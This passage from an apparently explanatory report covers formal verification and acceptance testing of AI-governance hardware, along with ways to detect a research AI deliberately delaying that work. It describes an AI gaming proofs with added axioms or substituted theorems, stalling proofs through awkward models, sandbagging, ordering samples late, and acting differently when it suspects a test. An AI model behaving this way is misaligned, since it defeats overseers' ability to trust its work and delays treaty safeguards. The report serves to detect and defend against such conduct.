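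A proof can pass the checker without establishing the intended specification. Proofs can rest on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof, so an AI could add "*u* never exceeds *L*" as an axiom and then "prove" the specification in one line. It could also prove a slightly different statement under the same name. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic therefore confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate tool compared the theorem with the statement in Lean's public mathematics library. A new governance device has no such public statement, so people have to write or at least approve one.

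*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a model can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about. Even the direction in which a program works through a list can make a proof easy or difficult. A hostile AI could also delay every later proof about a model by writing it awkwardly, though people and careless AIs write awkward models by accident too.

### Where trust remains

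seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers have proved that its code follows its specification, and their page *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually frank list of what that proof leaves out. A guarantee processor that ran on seL4 would inherit the whole list, and several items matter a lot under a treaty:

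- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it. A state that holds the chip could make this false.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, has already put the system into a correct state. A root of trust depends on code of just this kind. The developers did once prove an earlier version of it correct, so the gap need not be permanent.
- Other devices that can write directly to memory don't misbehave. AI chips normally have this ability, so someone would have to verify the software that controls them.
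- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers know that it does not, because it leaves out timing.

The compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can also introduce errors. In Anthropic's December tests, Claude found that the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, could accept supposedly safe code that used memory after the program had released it. One solution is to prove that the compiler is correct. Another is to verify the machine instructions themselves, as seL4's developers do on some types of processor.

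The checker can have bugs as well. In summer 2026, a bug in Lean's checker briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Hindustan Times notes that programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. A governance project should run at least two of them. It should also say which program did the checking, since "verifier" can refer to many different programs. Linux's eBPF verifier, for example, decides whether programs can safely run in the core of the operating system, and Claude found more than 100 bugs in it.

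seL4's developers advise anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, and the record of bugs in verified software supports them.

### Where the bugs were

*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that seL4's developers found 160 bugs in its C code, 16 during testing and the other 144 during verification. Constructing a proof can therefore be valuable even before the proof is complete.

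CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the original program. seL4's website quotes researchers who spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. By early 2011 they had found wrong-code errors in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's development version. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examined the bugs people had found in CompCert over the years, and none was in the verified parts. Two were in the rules for interpreting the source program, and a few were in the descriptions of particular processors. Most were in the unverified last stage, which writes out the machine instructions.

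Public descriptions of a proof often make it sound broader than it is. In October 2025, two companies announced a joint effort to verify "all of the core" components of SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug was found in the system, Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explained that the proofs had established strong security properties for certain parts of it, though someone who had read only the announcement could easily have assumed they covered the whole system.

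The same gap can appear in tools for checking AI. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular model generated a particular reply. Its developers used Lean to prove that a slow reference version of the verifying program accepts only valid claims. A fast version for daily use agreed with the slow one on every test, but this doesn't prove that they always agree. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean description and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. FlashProve also needs about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model, so for now it would suit spot checks better than constant monitoring.

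### True theorems that protect nothing

An error in the specification is worse than an error in the code, because the proof will still succeed. The counter can therefore be wrong even when every step of its proof is valid.

Suppose the treaty's cap of 10^24 operations applies to the whole hall of 1,000 chips, but the engineers prove the theorem for one chip at a time. They have shown that *u*₁ ≤ 10^24, *u*₂ ≤ 10^24 and so on. The rule requires something much stronger:

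*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₁₀₀₀ ≤ 10^24

The theorem permits the hall to perform 10^27 operations, a thousand times the cap. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would take about 32 years to reach its own limit, so in practice the counter would never stop it.

A theorem may also be proved only for jobs up to a certain size. If it covers jobs of fewer than 2^32 operations, about 4.3 billion, it applies only to jobs that the chip can finish in about four microseconds. Training jobs last for hours or days, and the chip could mishandle all of them without contradicting the theorem.

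The size of the counter can also cause a failure. Suppose each chip's share of the declared run, *L*, is 5 × 10^20 operations, and the chip stores its count, *u*, in 64 bits. The largest number that fits is about 1.8 × 10^19, so the count restarts from zero roughly every five hours. It can never exceed *L*, so *u* ≤ *L* is always true and the limit never stops the chip. The specification should have limited the number of operations the chip actually performs, and required a proof that *u* always equals that number.

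The specification has to require the chip to run every job its licence allows, as well as to block jobs that exceed it. Otherwise, a chip that ran no jobs would meet the specification. In August 2026, zkSecurity, a firm that studies systems like SP1 Hypercube, found that proofs about these systems had almost entirely covered soundness (the system accepts no false claim) rather than completeness (it accepts every true one). In a treaty, a gap in completeness could lead to accusations against a state that has kept the rules.

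### What a proof costs

seL4 was long the standard example of how expensive this work is. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says that the proof covers 7,500 lines of C and takes up 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages, all written by hand. Verification took about 20 person-years, and the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25.

Weaker properties take much less work to prove. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) studied 73 small proofs that parts of four embedded operating systems make no memory errors, within set bounds. The median proof took 72 minutes to develop and covered 185 lines of C. At that rate, 1,200 lines of start-up code would take about eight hours. But these proofs wouldn't show that the code starts only approved software.

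AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which the Rocq checker then accepted.

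EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux, and each program does only one thing at a time. Claude fixed some of the bugs before completing the proofs, so in those cases the proofs apply to the repaired code and not to older copies still in use.

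A proof that covers only inputs up to a set size can miss bugs that larger inputs trigger. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes. Had the researchers set the limit at 32 megabytes instead of 64, the proof could have succeeded with the bug still there. A checkpoint from a large training run may take up a terabyte, more than 15,000 times the 64-megabyte limit, so a similar proof about a program that reads checkpoints would not cover the files that program was built to read. A program that approves every licence request could also pass a proof that only rules out crashes.

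Neither project is a good basis on its own for estimating how much work it would take to verify a governance device. A feasibility report that cites only seL4's 20 person-years will make verification look much slower than it now is, while one that cites only the 123 libraries will make it look too easy, because Claude derived those specifications from existing tests and proved a much weaker property than seL4's developers did. Theorem's *lf-lean* claims a 350-fold speed-up over manual work, but for translating material from Rocq to Lean, where people could define once how to generate all the specifications. They can't do that for the rules of a new treaty. As Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, somebody must first write down how the software should behave, and designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it.

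### What to prove

The best candidates are small pieces of code with rules that people can state exactly and that everything else depends on:

| Component | Property worth proving | What other checks must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | The chip starts only software whose hash is on the approved list | Whether the approved software is safe, and whether anyone has tampered with the chip |
| Licence logic | All chips under one licence together stay within its limit, even after restarts | Whether every operation reaches the counter |
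| Update rules | No update takes effect without a higher version number and valid signatures from five different parties | Whether the parties understood what they signed |

If AI did most of the work of writing proofs, leaving these three unproved would be hard to justify. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is also a much better candidate for formal verification than the AI chip beside it, because it is small and open-source.

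Formal verification is poorly suited to physical tampering, because nobody can write a complete mathematical description of what a laboratory might do to a chip. Engineers can prove that the chip erases its keys when a sensor signals a break-in, but not that the sensor will detect every break-in. They also cannot prove that a workload is harmless, because nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous one. They can only prove a substitute property, such as the number of operations, and people have to decide whether the substitute is good enough.

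### How to review a proof

The reviewer should start with the specification, reading the formal text before any English summary because the same AI may have written both. It helps to have someone who hasn't seen the treaty translate the formal text back into plain language. If the translation doesn't match the treaty, the specification needs revision, however good the proof is. A specification of several thousand lines is a warning sign, since few people will read all of it carefully.

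A clear specification also makes other methods more effective. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs. With only the source code, it found 11 by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal arguments that the code was correct. When the researchers also gave it the rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20 by reviewing the code and all 21 by writing informal arguments.

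Next, the reviewer should **list the assumptions**, including axioms, size limits, unverified code and conditions in the theorem itself. A theorem that begins "if the operator has not modified the software" may be true and easy to prove, but it doesn't cover an operator who does modify the software, and the mechanism is meant to constrain the operator. Each assumption needs someone responsible for checking it by other means. For example, inspectors would check seL4's assumption that the hardware has not been tampered with.

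The last and most useful step is to **look for a violation that the theorem permits**. The reviewer describes a forbidden outcome, such as "the hall performs 10^25 operations without approval", and asks the engineers or the AI to prove that it can't happen. If they can't, the theorem may be too weak, or another check may have to cover the case. For the update rules, a reviewer might ask whether one party could approve an update alone. If the specification requires "five valid signatures" but not "from five different parties", the proof would be correct even if one party could sign five times.

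## Telling deliberate delay from ordinary difficulty

A proof checker can reject a faulty proof, but it can't show that a sound proof should have been finished two years earlier. To judge whether work is late, a manager needs to know how long it should take, and nobody knows this very well for verification technologies.

### How long the work should take

Scher and Thiergart give an unusually broad set of estimates, dating from November 2024. Each covers the time needed to design a mechanism and put it into use:

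| Mechanism | Estimated time | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | High |
| Licences added to existing chips by a firmware update | 1–3 years | Medium |
| Secure enclaves | 1–4 years | Medium |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years | High |
| Repeating parts of a training run | 1–5 years | Medium |
| Location tracking by ping | 2–4 years | High |
| FlexHEG | 2–5 years | Medium |

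"High" means that the researchers know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that something still has to be invented, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably do it in a year. The researchers have low confidence in most of the figures and call the underlying assumptions very optimistic. One assumption is political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Governments have made no such effort, so the two years that have passed since the estimates are not evidence that anybody held the work back.

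Other estimates are about as loose. Ansari cites earlier analysts' estimate of up to eight years in all for chips that count their own operations, but no working prototype exists to check it against. Harack and colleagues give an even vaguer estimate, a "few years", for rules on data-centre computation. With ranges this wide, a FlexHEG project that could have finished in two years can take five and still be on schedule.

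Much of the time is spent waiting. Engineers can't change a chip until the next design, which then takes months to manufacture before anyone can test a sample. An enclosure has to withstand heat and aging as well as attack, and engineers have to build another after each failure. Certifiers and rival governments then want to examine the result for themselves. Few people are available to do the work. Ansari observes that policy researchers write nearly all the literature on governing AI through hardware, while hardware engineers rarely consider governance. Commercial funding is also scarce, because few customers will pay for a chip secured against its owner.

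AI can speed up only part of this. It can write code and proofs, search designs for faults, run simulations and analyse test results. It can't make a wafer move through a factory faster, age an enclosure by five years in a week, or persuade a rival government to trust the result. If *A* is the time for the work that AI can speed up, *k* is how many times faster AI does it, and *B* is everything else, the total is:

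*T* = *A*/*k* + *B*

Suppose a project would take people 48 months, with 18 for design, software and analysis and 30 for the rest, including manufacturing. If AI does the first part ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project still takes 1.8 + 30 = 31.8 months. A research AI that promises to finish in five months has probably left out manufacturing time. But if the design, software and analysis still take 18 months, the manager has good reason to ask why.

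*B* is not quite fixed, since a good simulation can find a fault that would otherwise require a second manufacturing run. Some of the waiting can also start early, so an AI that schedules the work could delay the project by months by ordering test samples late, and nothing in its code would look wrong.

### What nine months costs

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of November 20, found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If a verification project slips by nine months, time horizons double 2.5 times in the meantime:

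2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. At the current rate of progress, they would reach about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, in another nine months. A team that based its threat model on today's models and delivered its mechanism nine months later would face these more capable ones.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the factor of 5.7 could range from about 4.8 to 6.9. The horizons are less certain, and one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

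A more serious doubt is whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that they don't, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

At lower success rates, OpenAI's figures still show rapid growth. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on tasks half as long in March (23%), so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Even at exactly one doubling in seven months, that length would grow by a factor of 2.4 during a nine-month slip.

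Delay also costs coverage, and here the loss comes in steps. Each generation of chips has a design freeze, a date after which engineers can't add anything new. Suppose there is one freeze a year, the world has 20 million AI chips, and the number doubles every year. (The apparent growth since 2022 is not far from that rate.) If nobody scraps or retrofits old chips, the number without the mechanism develops like this:

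| Years after the first design ships | Total chips | Without the mechanism, if it made the freeze | Without the mechanism, if it missed by one freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 million | 20 million (50%) | 40 million (100%) |
| 2 | 80 million | 20 million (25%) | 40 million (50%) |
| 3 | 160 million | 20 million (13%) | 40 million (25%) |

Chips made during the missed year make up half of the world's chips by the end of that year. A project that misses the freeze by a week loses as much coverage as one that misses it by eleven months. Managers should watch the slack in the schedule before each freeze more closely than the average pace of work, because a short delay just before the freeze does far more harm than a long one just after it.

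### The big hole

People have disagreed before about whether a verification problem was hard or merely convenient. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations to police a ban on nuclear tests. They expected it to detect the seismic waves from underground explosions as small as about five kilotons. Early the next year, Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND argued that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a very large underground cavity. Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban, supported them. He had already written with Latter in favour of continued testing.

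The physics is fairly simple. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and pushes it permanently outwards, which sends out strong waves. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the wall, and the rock only flexes and springs back. For an explosion of energy *W* in a cavity of volume *V*, the pressure *p* is roughly:

*p* = (*γ* − 1)*W*/*V*

where *γ* is a constant that depends on the gas. As long as the rock springs back, the size of the slow seismic waves depends on *p* × *V*, which equals (*γ* − 1)*W*. The volume cancels out. So once the cavity is big enough, digging further gains nothing, and there is a limit to how much anyone can muffle an explosion.

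Latter and colleagues put that limit at a factor of about 300. Chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine, beginning at the end of 1959, confirmed the effect and gave a factor of roughly 100. The United States did not test it with a nuclear explosion until 1966, when it set off the 0.38-kiloton Sterling device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and measured a reduction factor of about 70. The reduction was much smaller at higher frequencies, which later gave seismologists another way to look for muffled tests.

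The prediction was therefore too high by a factor of about four, but the network of 1958 would have missed a muffled 15-kiloton explosion, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, either way. The explosion would have looked like 50 tons at the predicted factor and about 210 tons at the measured one. The better answer to the objection was the difficulty of digging the hole in secret. Full muffling in deep salt takes about 65,000 cubic metres per kiloton, so a cheat would have needed to hollow out nearly a million cubic metres, in a sphere some 120 metres across.

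Hans Bethe, a physicist who wanted a ban, accepted the theory and had to present it to the Soviet delegation in Geneva in November 1959. He later wrote that he was embarrassed to explain to the other side how it might cheat. The Soviet scientists at first tried to refute the theory. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only those underground tests above a certain seismic magnitude, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Muffling was only one reason for these limits. The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and the May 1960 summit collapsed because the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

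Teller's motive was well known, but it did not make the calculation wrong, and the calculation did not justify everything that opponents of a ban drew from it. The argument moved forward because Bethe, who had good reason to want the theory to fail, checked it, and somebody then paid for an experiment. A manager whose research AI reports an obstacle can take the same two steps without settling what the AI wants. A reviewer who would like the obstacle to go away can look for an error, and a small trial can measure how large the obstacle is.

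### "Potentially infeasible"

The current dispute over tracking chips is similar, and no AI is a party to it. When lawmakers were preparing the Chip Security Act in 2025, Representative John Moolenaar said that the technology for location tracking already existed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarises a Semafor investigation in which former staffers say Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology, and that the tracking would be easy to spoof even then.

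In public, Nvidia argued mostly against kill switches, which the bill did not require. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's position that any secret backdoor is a dangerous vulnerability. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software. The Decoder reported that the feature would come first to the Blackwell generation, and Freedom Bunker reported that Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately for months.

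Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays the interview, including Foster's statement that they never put this in writing.

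Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so there is only one account of the conversation. The silence proves little, because Nvidia's chief executive resigned the same day and the company could have had many reasons not to talk to reporters. When asked about tracking in early October, Nvidia had sent a statement calling the diversion of its chips insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The statement disputes the need for tracking but doesn't address whether tracking is possible. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia decided at the end of November to make some overseas cloud providers use its tool, which is better evidence than the silence or the statement.

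The objection's claim about entirely new technology looks wrong, since Nvidia had working software within months. Its claim about spoofing is harder to dismiss. Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based tracking as highly feasible but doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a physical attack. A company could honestly say "of course" about software for cooperative customers and "potentially infeasible" about a check that has to withstand a smuggler with a laboratory. The bill also accepts site inspections, which are clearly feasible. Anyone who calls a requirement infeasible should have to specify which version they mean and which adversary it would have to withstand.

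Chipmakers have sales to protect, a state that expects to break a treaty gains from late verification, and a cloud company may not want inspectors in its buildings. Some supporters also have interests, like the shipment-tracking companies whose letter Slashdot carried. These interests shape what a research AI reads. An AI that surveyed the written record in spring 2026 would have found the association's letter and no admission by Nvidia that the requirements were practical. It could have reported serious doubts about feasibility in good faith, and its report would have delayed the work as much as a dishonest one.

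### Signs a manager can check

**Estimates that lengthen without new evidence** are the most familiar sign of deliberate delay, but honest projects often show it too. Suppose a project needs one missing idea, and the team has a 4% chance of finding it each month. The expected wait is 25 months. If the team has found nothing after a year, the expected wait is still 25 months, so an honest team will estimate "about two years" both times. A run of delays is also weak evidence. If three quarters of all revisions in ordinary engineering push the date back (an invented figure), seven revisions in a row will all do so about 13% of the time.

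When a project consists of known steps, a team can't credibly blame a delay on a missing idea. A manager can therefore ask the team to break every estimate into the remaining steps, with a time for each, and to log the test result or event behind every change. A second team, using a different model, then makes its own estimate from the log without seeing the first team's estimates. If the two teams' completion dates are about the same, the work is probably just hard. If the second team's date is much earlier, the first team should be able to name the step that the second one overlooked.

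**A demand for a perfect solution before an adequate one** can be reasonable, because a faulty check may be worse than none. The test is whether the objection is specific. An engineer who honestly thinks the adequate version is dangerous can say which party it would fail to stop and what decision would go wrong as a result. Another test is whether the adequate version would take resources from the better one. If both need the same scarce engineers, the objection has some merit. If they don't compete for anything, the team can deploy the adequate version with its limits stated. A manager can also compare the standards the AI applies to different systems. If it accepts a 5% miss rate in the company's fraud detection but demands certainty from a location check, it should explain the difference.

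**Effort that drifts to easier problems** is hard to see in a progress report because the number of finished tasks keeps rising. A FlexHEG team might complete 95 of 100 tasks while making no progress for months on the enclosure, which determines the finish date. Agents drift this way even without a motive, because they are much better at some tasks than others and work tends to shift toward the tasks they can finish. At OpenAI, for example, they succeed more than twice as often at monitoring training runs as at launching them. The manager should measure the share of time and computing power that goes to the step that determines the finish date. If that share is falling, the team can give the step its own budget, which the AI can't use for anything else. If drift was the cause, progress should pick up. If the AI uses up the budget on preparatory studies, a person or another model should take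 over the step.

**Slower progress than on comparable tasks** gives the most informative test, because a manager can run it as an experiment. Checking a signature, for example, is equally difficult whether it comes from a treaty chip or a payment terminal. The team takes 20 tasks from the project and writes a second version of each, with the same technical content but a purpose unrelated to AI governance. Fresh copies of the AI do both versions, and the team compares the times. If the purpose made no difference, the governance version would be slower in about half the pairs, and the chance of it being slower in 15 or more of the 20 would be only about 2%.

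That result could also have an innocent cause. Legal language may confuse the model, or the model may take extra care over anything that sounds official. If so, it should be just as slow on a third version written for a regulation unrelated to AI, such as one on aircraft maintenance. Suppose only the governance version is slow, and that an AI holding the work back would produce this result half the time, while an ordinary AI would produce it 2% of the time. A manager who initially saw a 5% chance that the AI was holding the work back should now put it at about 57%.

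A normal result is less informative because a capable model may guess that it is being tested, as in the tests of sabotage, and work at full speed on all three versions. Choices such as which enclosure to develop first are also harder to disguise than small tasks, so the manager has to rely on a second opinion for them.

Project managers can give the next milestone to a different model or a human team before they know whether the delay was deliberate. Reassigning it takes about the same effort, and gets the work moving, whether the first AI was unwilling or merely bad at the job. The reason for the delay matters mainly for the AI's other work. If the AI was deliberately holding this project back, people will have to re-examine everything else it has done, including whatever it delivered on time.

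### Limiting the harm of a late mechanism

Several measures could be in place within a year or two. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if they were given access. They would also have the two sides jointly watch every gate that equipment passes through, as inspectors did at missile factories under the START nuclear treaty. An even simpler check for chips that nobody can yet monitor is to take them out of their racks, where a camera can confirm that they aren't training anything.

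Some technical measures can be used in a weaker form if everyone knows how weak they are. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding licences to existing chips by firmware update. These licences would be very unlikely to withstand attack by a state on their own, but cameras that watch for tampering would help. Ansari points out that Nvidia's H100 already has internal counters for its operations. Engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they would be a poor basis for a treaty. A domestic regulator could still use them with cooperative cloud companies while others develop a protected counter.

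Other steps reduce the harm from a missed freeze. A chipmaker can leave space and connections for an unfinished mechanism so technicians can add it later. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. They also warn that making enough sensors to monitor the world's chips could take many months or even a couple of years. They assumed a few million chips, and there are now about 20 million, so the factories need orders well before the design is perfect. Developers can start keeping hashed training records now, since a method that arrives in 2029 can examine a run from 2027 only if someone kept the records.

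An agreement can also change who gains from delay. For example, it could halve the cap on training if chips can't count their own operations by an agreed date, and halve it again every six months until they can. A company or an AI that wants to train large models would then want the counter finished. But a party that wants its rival's training to shrink might prefer the counter to be late. Everyone else would be under pressure to accept a counter that didn't work as the date approached, so the people who decide whether it passes should have no stake in whether the deadline is met.

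## Testing and accepting a mechanism that AI helped to build

The people who decide whether to accept the mechanism should choose their tests before it arrives, because afterwards they will be tempted to adjust the tests to suit it. The procedure below draws on ordinary engineering practice and on nuclear arms control, where inspectors have had to judge equipment that the other side built or kept. Using the procedure doesn't require deciding whether the AI was misaligned.

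### Five steps to acceptance

1. **People fix the requirements and thresholds.** An AI can comment on drafts, but a named person approves every number before building starts. If honest chips later fail a 13 ms location check, the builders can add landmarks or openly ask for a different limit. They can't change the limit themselves.
2. **Separate teams build and test.** The testers work from the requirements and don't see the builders' own tests. A single team that misread a requirement would probably repeat the mistake in its tests, and the mechanism would pass.
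3. **The builders publish the design,** including source code, circuit diagrams and build instructions. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, ask for documentation detailed enough for an independent party to make a copy. The best way to check this is to have someone try.
4. **The project pays outsiders to find faults.** Security researchers told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to stress-test their products. Companies that offer rewards seldom pay more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. A flaw in a treaty mechanism could be worth far more than that to a state.
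5. **Deployment starts where a failure would do little harm.** The first site might be a domestic data centre that inspectors still visit, so they can compare the mechanism's results with their own. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full treaty in stages.

For the fourth step, IFP proposes a contest in which each team gets a cluster of less than a megawatt. The hall of 1,000 chips would be near the top of that range. The teams make mock agreements about how they will use their chips, and can win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team broke one. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for ways around the checks in a pilot data centre.

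Any repair changes the design, so the testers have to repeat the relevant tests on the repaired version. A first year without incidents at a cooperative site is encouraging but weak evidence that the mechanism is sound, because some flaws cause no trouble until someone exploits them.

### Equipment that the other side could have altered

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. Around 2000, Russia was to build measuring equipment for a plutonium store at Mayak that American inspectors would rely on. The equipment would show the inspectors little more than "pass" or "fail", because the full measurements could reveal secrets about weapons. Russia needed to know that the equipment revealed nothing else. The inspectors needed to know that the result was true, a problem specialists call authentication.

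Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, were most concerned about a hidden switch, a feature that does nothing until it receives a signal and then gives a false "pass". Ordinary tests would not find it unless the host sent the signal during the test. They concluded that inspectors must be able to examine all the hardware and software, and that both should be simple, with no unnecessary functions. Designers have to plan for this from the start. For example, buying software without its source code might save a little money at first but make authentication much more expensive. If the inspectors can't trust the equipment, the money spent on it is wasted, because they are still relying on the host's word for what is in the container.

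Each side would also like to be the last to examine the equipment in private. MacArthur and colleagues suggest a way round this:

1. Both sides design the equipment together and keep identical reference copies.
2. The host examines several finished units to make sure they won't leak secrets.
3. The inspectors choose one unit at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals.
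4. The inspectors' laboratory takes its unit apart and compares it with the design.
5. Both sides test the unit chosen for the inspection, then use it.

The host can't know which units the inspectors will take home, so altering any of them is risky. Neither side may include a "black box", meaning any part that the other doesn't fully understand. By that standard, a program that a research AI wrote and no person can explain is a black box, even if everyone has the source code. The builders should simplify or replace it.

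This procedure assumes that both governments want the agreement to work. They also take turns as host and inspector, which discourages each from exploiting its role. A misaligned AI working for one of them might not want the agreement to work, and because it would never switch roles, taking turns would not discourage it in the same way.

Simple components make the examination much easier. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an inspection device around the 6502, a 1970s processor, in an old Apple IIe computer. The processor has 4,237 transistors, while modern ones have billions, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit. It was designed about forty years earlier, so its designers could hardly have built in a way to cheat in a warhead inspection. In 300 trials, half with the right radioactive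 source and half with a slightly different one, the results for the two sources were clearly distinct. Each measurement took two or three minutes.

A processor this slow could not record the traffic of an AI cluster. It might still compare two short results and switch on a light, which is close to what the small supervising device does in the MIRI design. A new chip can be just as simple, but it lacks the assurance that an old one's age provides, because a research AI may have helped to design it.

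Authentication has been difficult in practice. Kütt and Glaser wrote that nearly thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system for checking warheads. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that devices for measuring warheads' radiation may need another five to ten years of development.

NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) describes how Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling an imaginary warhead. In the 2009 exercise, the teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment. In 2010, the inspectors randomly chose two sets of seals, one to take away and destroy in tests and one for the container. But both sides lost sight of the second set at times before it went on the container, so nobody could be sure these were still the seals the inspectors had chosen.

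Both teams reported high confidence after the 2009 exercise, despite obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures. The host and inspectors had also grown friendlier during the week. Acceptance should therefore depend on recorded test results, with little weight given to the participants' confidence. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), which gives the view of specialists who look for weaknesses in security systems, warns that seals and pass/fail devices are especially likely to make people feel secure without providing much security.

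### Opening units at random

Suppose a factory delivers 50 traffic recorders, and someone has altered 5 of them. If inspectors open 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered recorder is:

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41) ≈ 69%

Opening 22 recorders would raise the chance of finding an altered one to 95% but leave only 28 to use. If only one had been altered, opening 10 would give a 20% chance of finding it.

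These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered unit it opens. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether laboratories can do this. One team made small changes to the designs of four chips, and another looked for every difference between the designs and microscope images of the finished chips. The second team missed some changes on the chips with the smallest features, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. If a laboratory recognised an altered recorder only four times in five, the chance of finding one among the 10 would fall from 69% to 59%.

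The inspectors should choose the units themselves, after delivery, using dice or another method that nobody can predict. They also need to keep the chosen units in sight from then on, or the exact arithmetic will apply to a different set of units from the ones in use.

Opening recorders at random, like a chip teardown, can't reveal a flaw in the shared design, because all 50 recorders contain it. Puschner and colleagues' method assumes that the original design is sound. The design therefore needs its own review, however many units are opened.

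### Planting faults to test the reviewers

If reviewers find no faults in a design, it might have none, or the reviewers might be bad at finding them. To tell the difference, a separate team can plant known faults in a copy of the design and count how many the reviewers find.

Suppose the team plants 20 faults. The reviewers find 12 of them, along with 9 faults that nobody planted. They found 60% of the planted faults, so if they found the same share of the real ones, the calculation is:

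9 / 0.6 = 15 real faults, of which 15 − 9 = 6 remain unfound

With only 20 planted faults, the reviewers' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real faults between about 11 and 25.

The larger problem is that real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. If the reviewers find only 30% of the real faults, the 9 they found imply a total of 30, with 21 still unfound. Hostile faults are particularly likely to be hard to find, because whoever made them wanted them to survive a review. Suppose the design has 15 ordinary faults and 3 hostile ones, and the reviewers have a 10% chance of finding each hostile fault. They will miss all three 73% of the time. If they also find 9 of the ordinary faults, the estimate will still be 15, which leaves out the hostile faults, the ones that matter most. The estimate is therefore best treated as a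 minimum.

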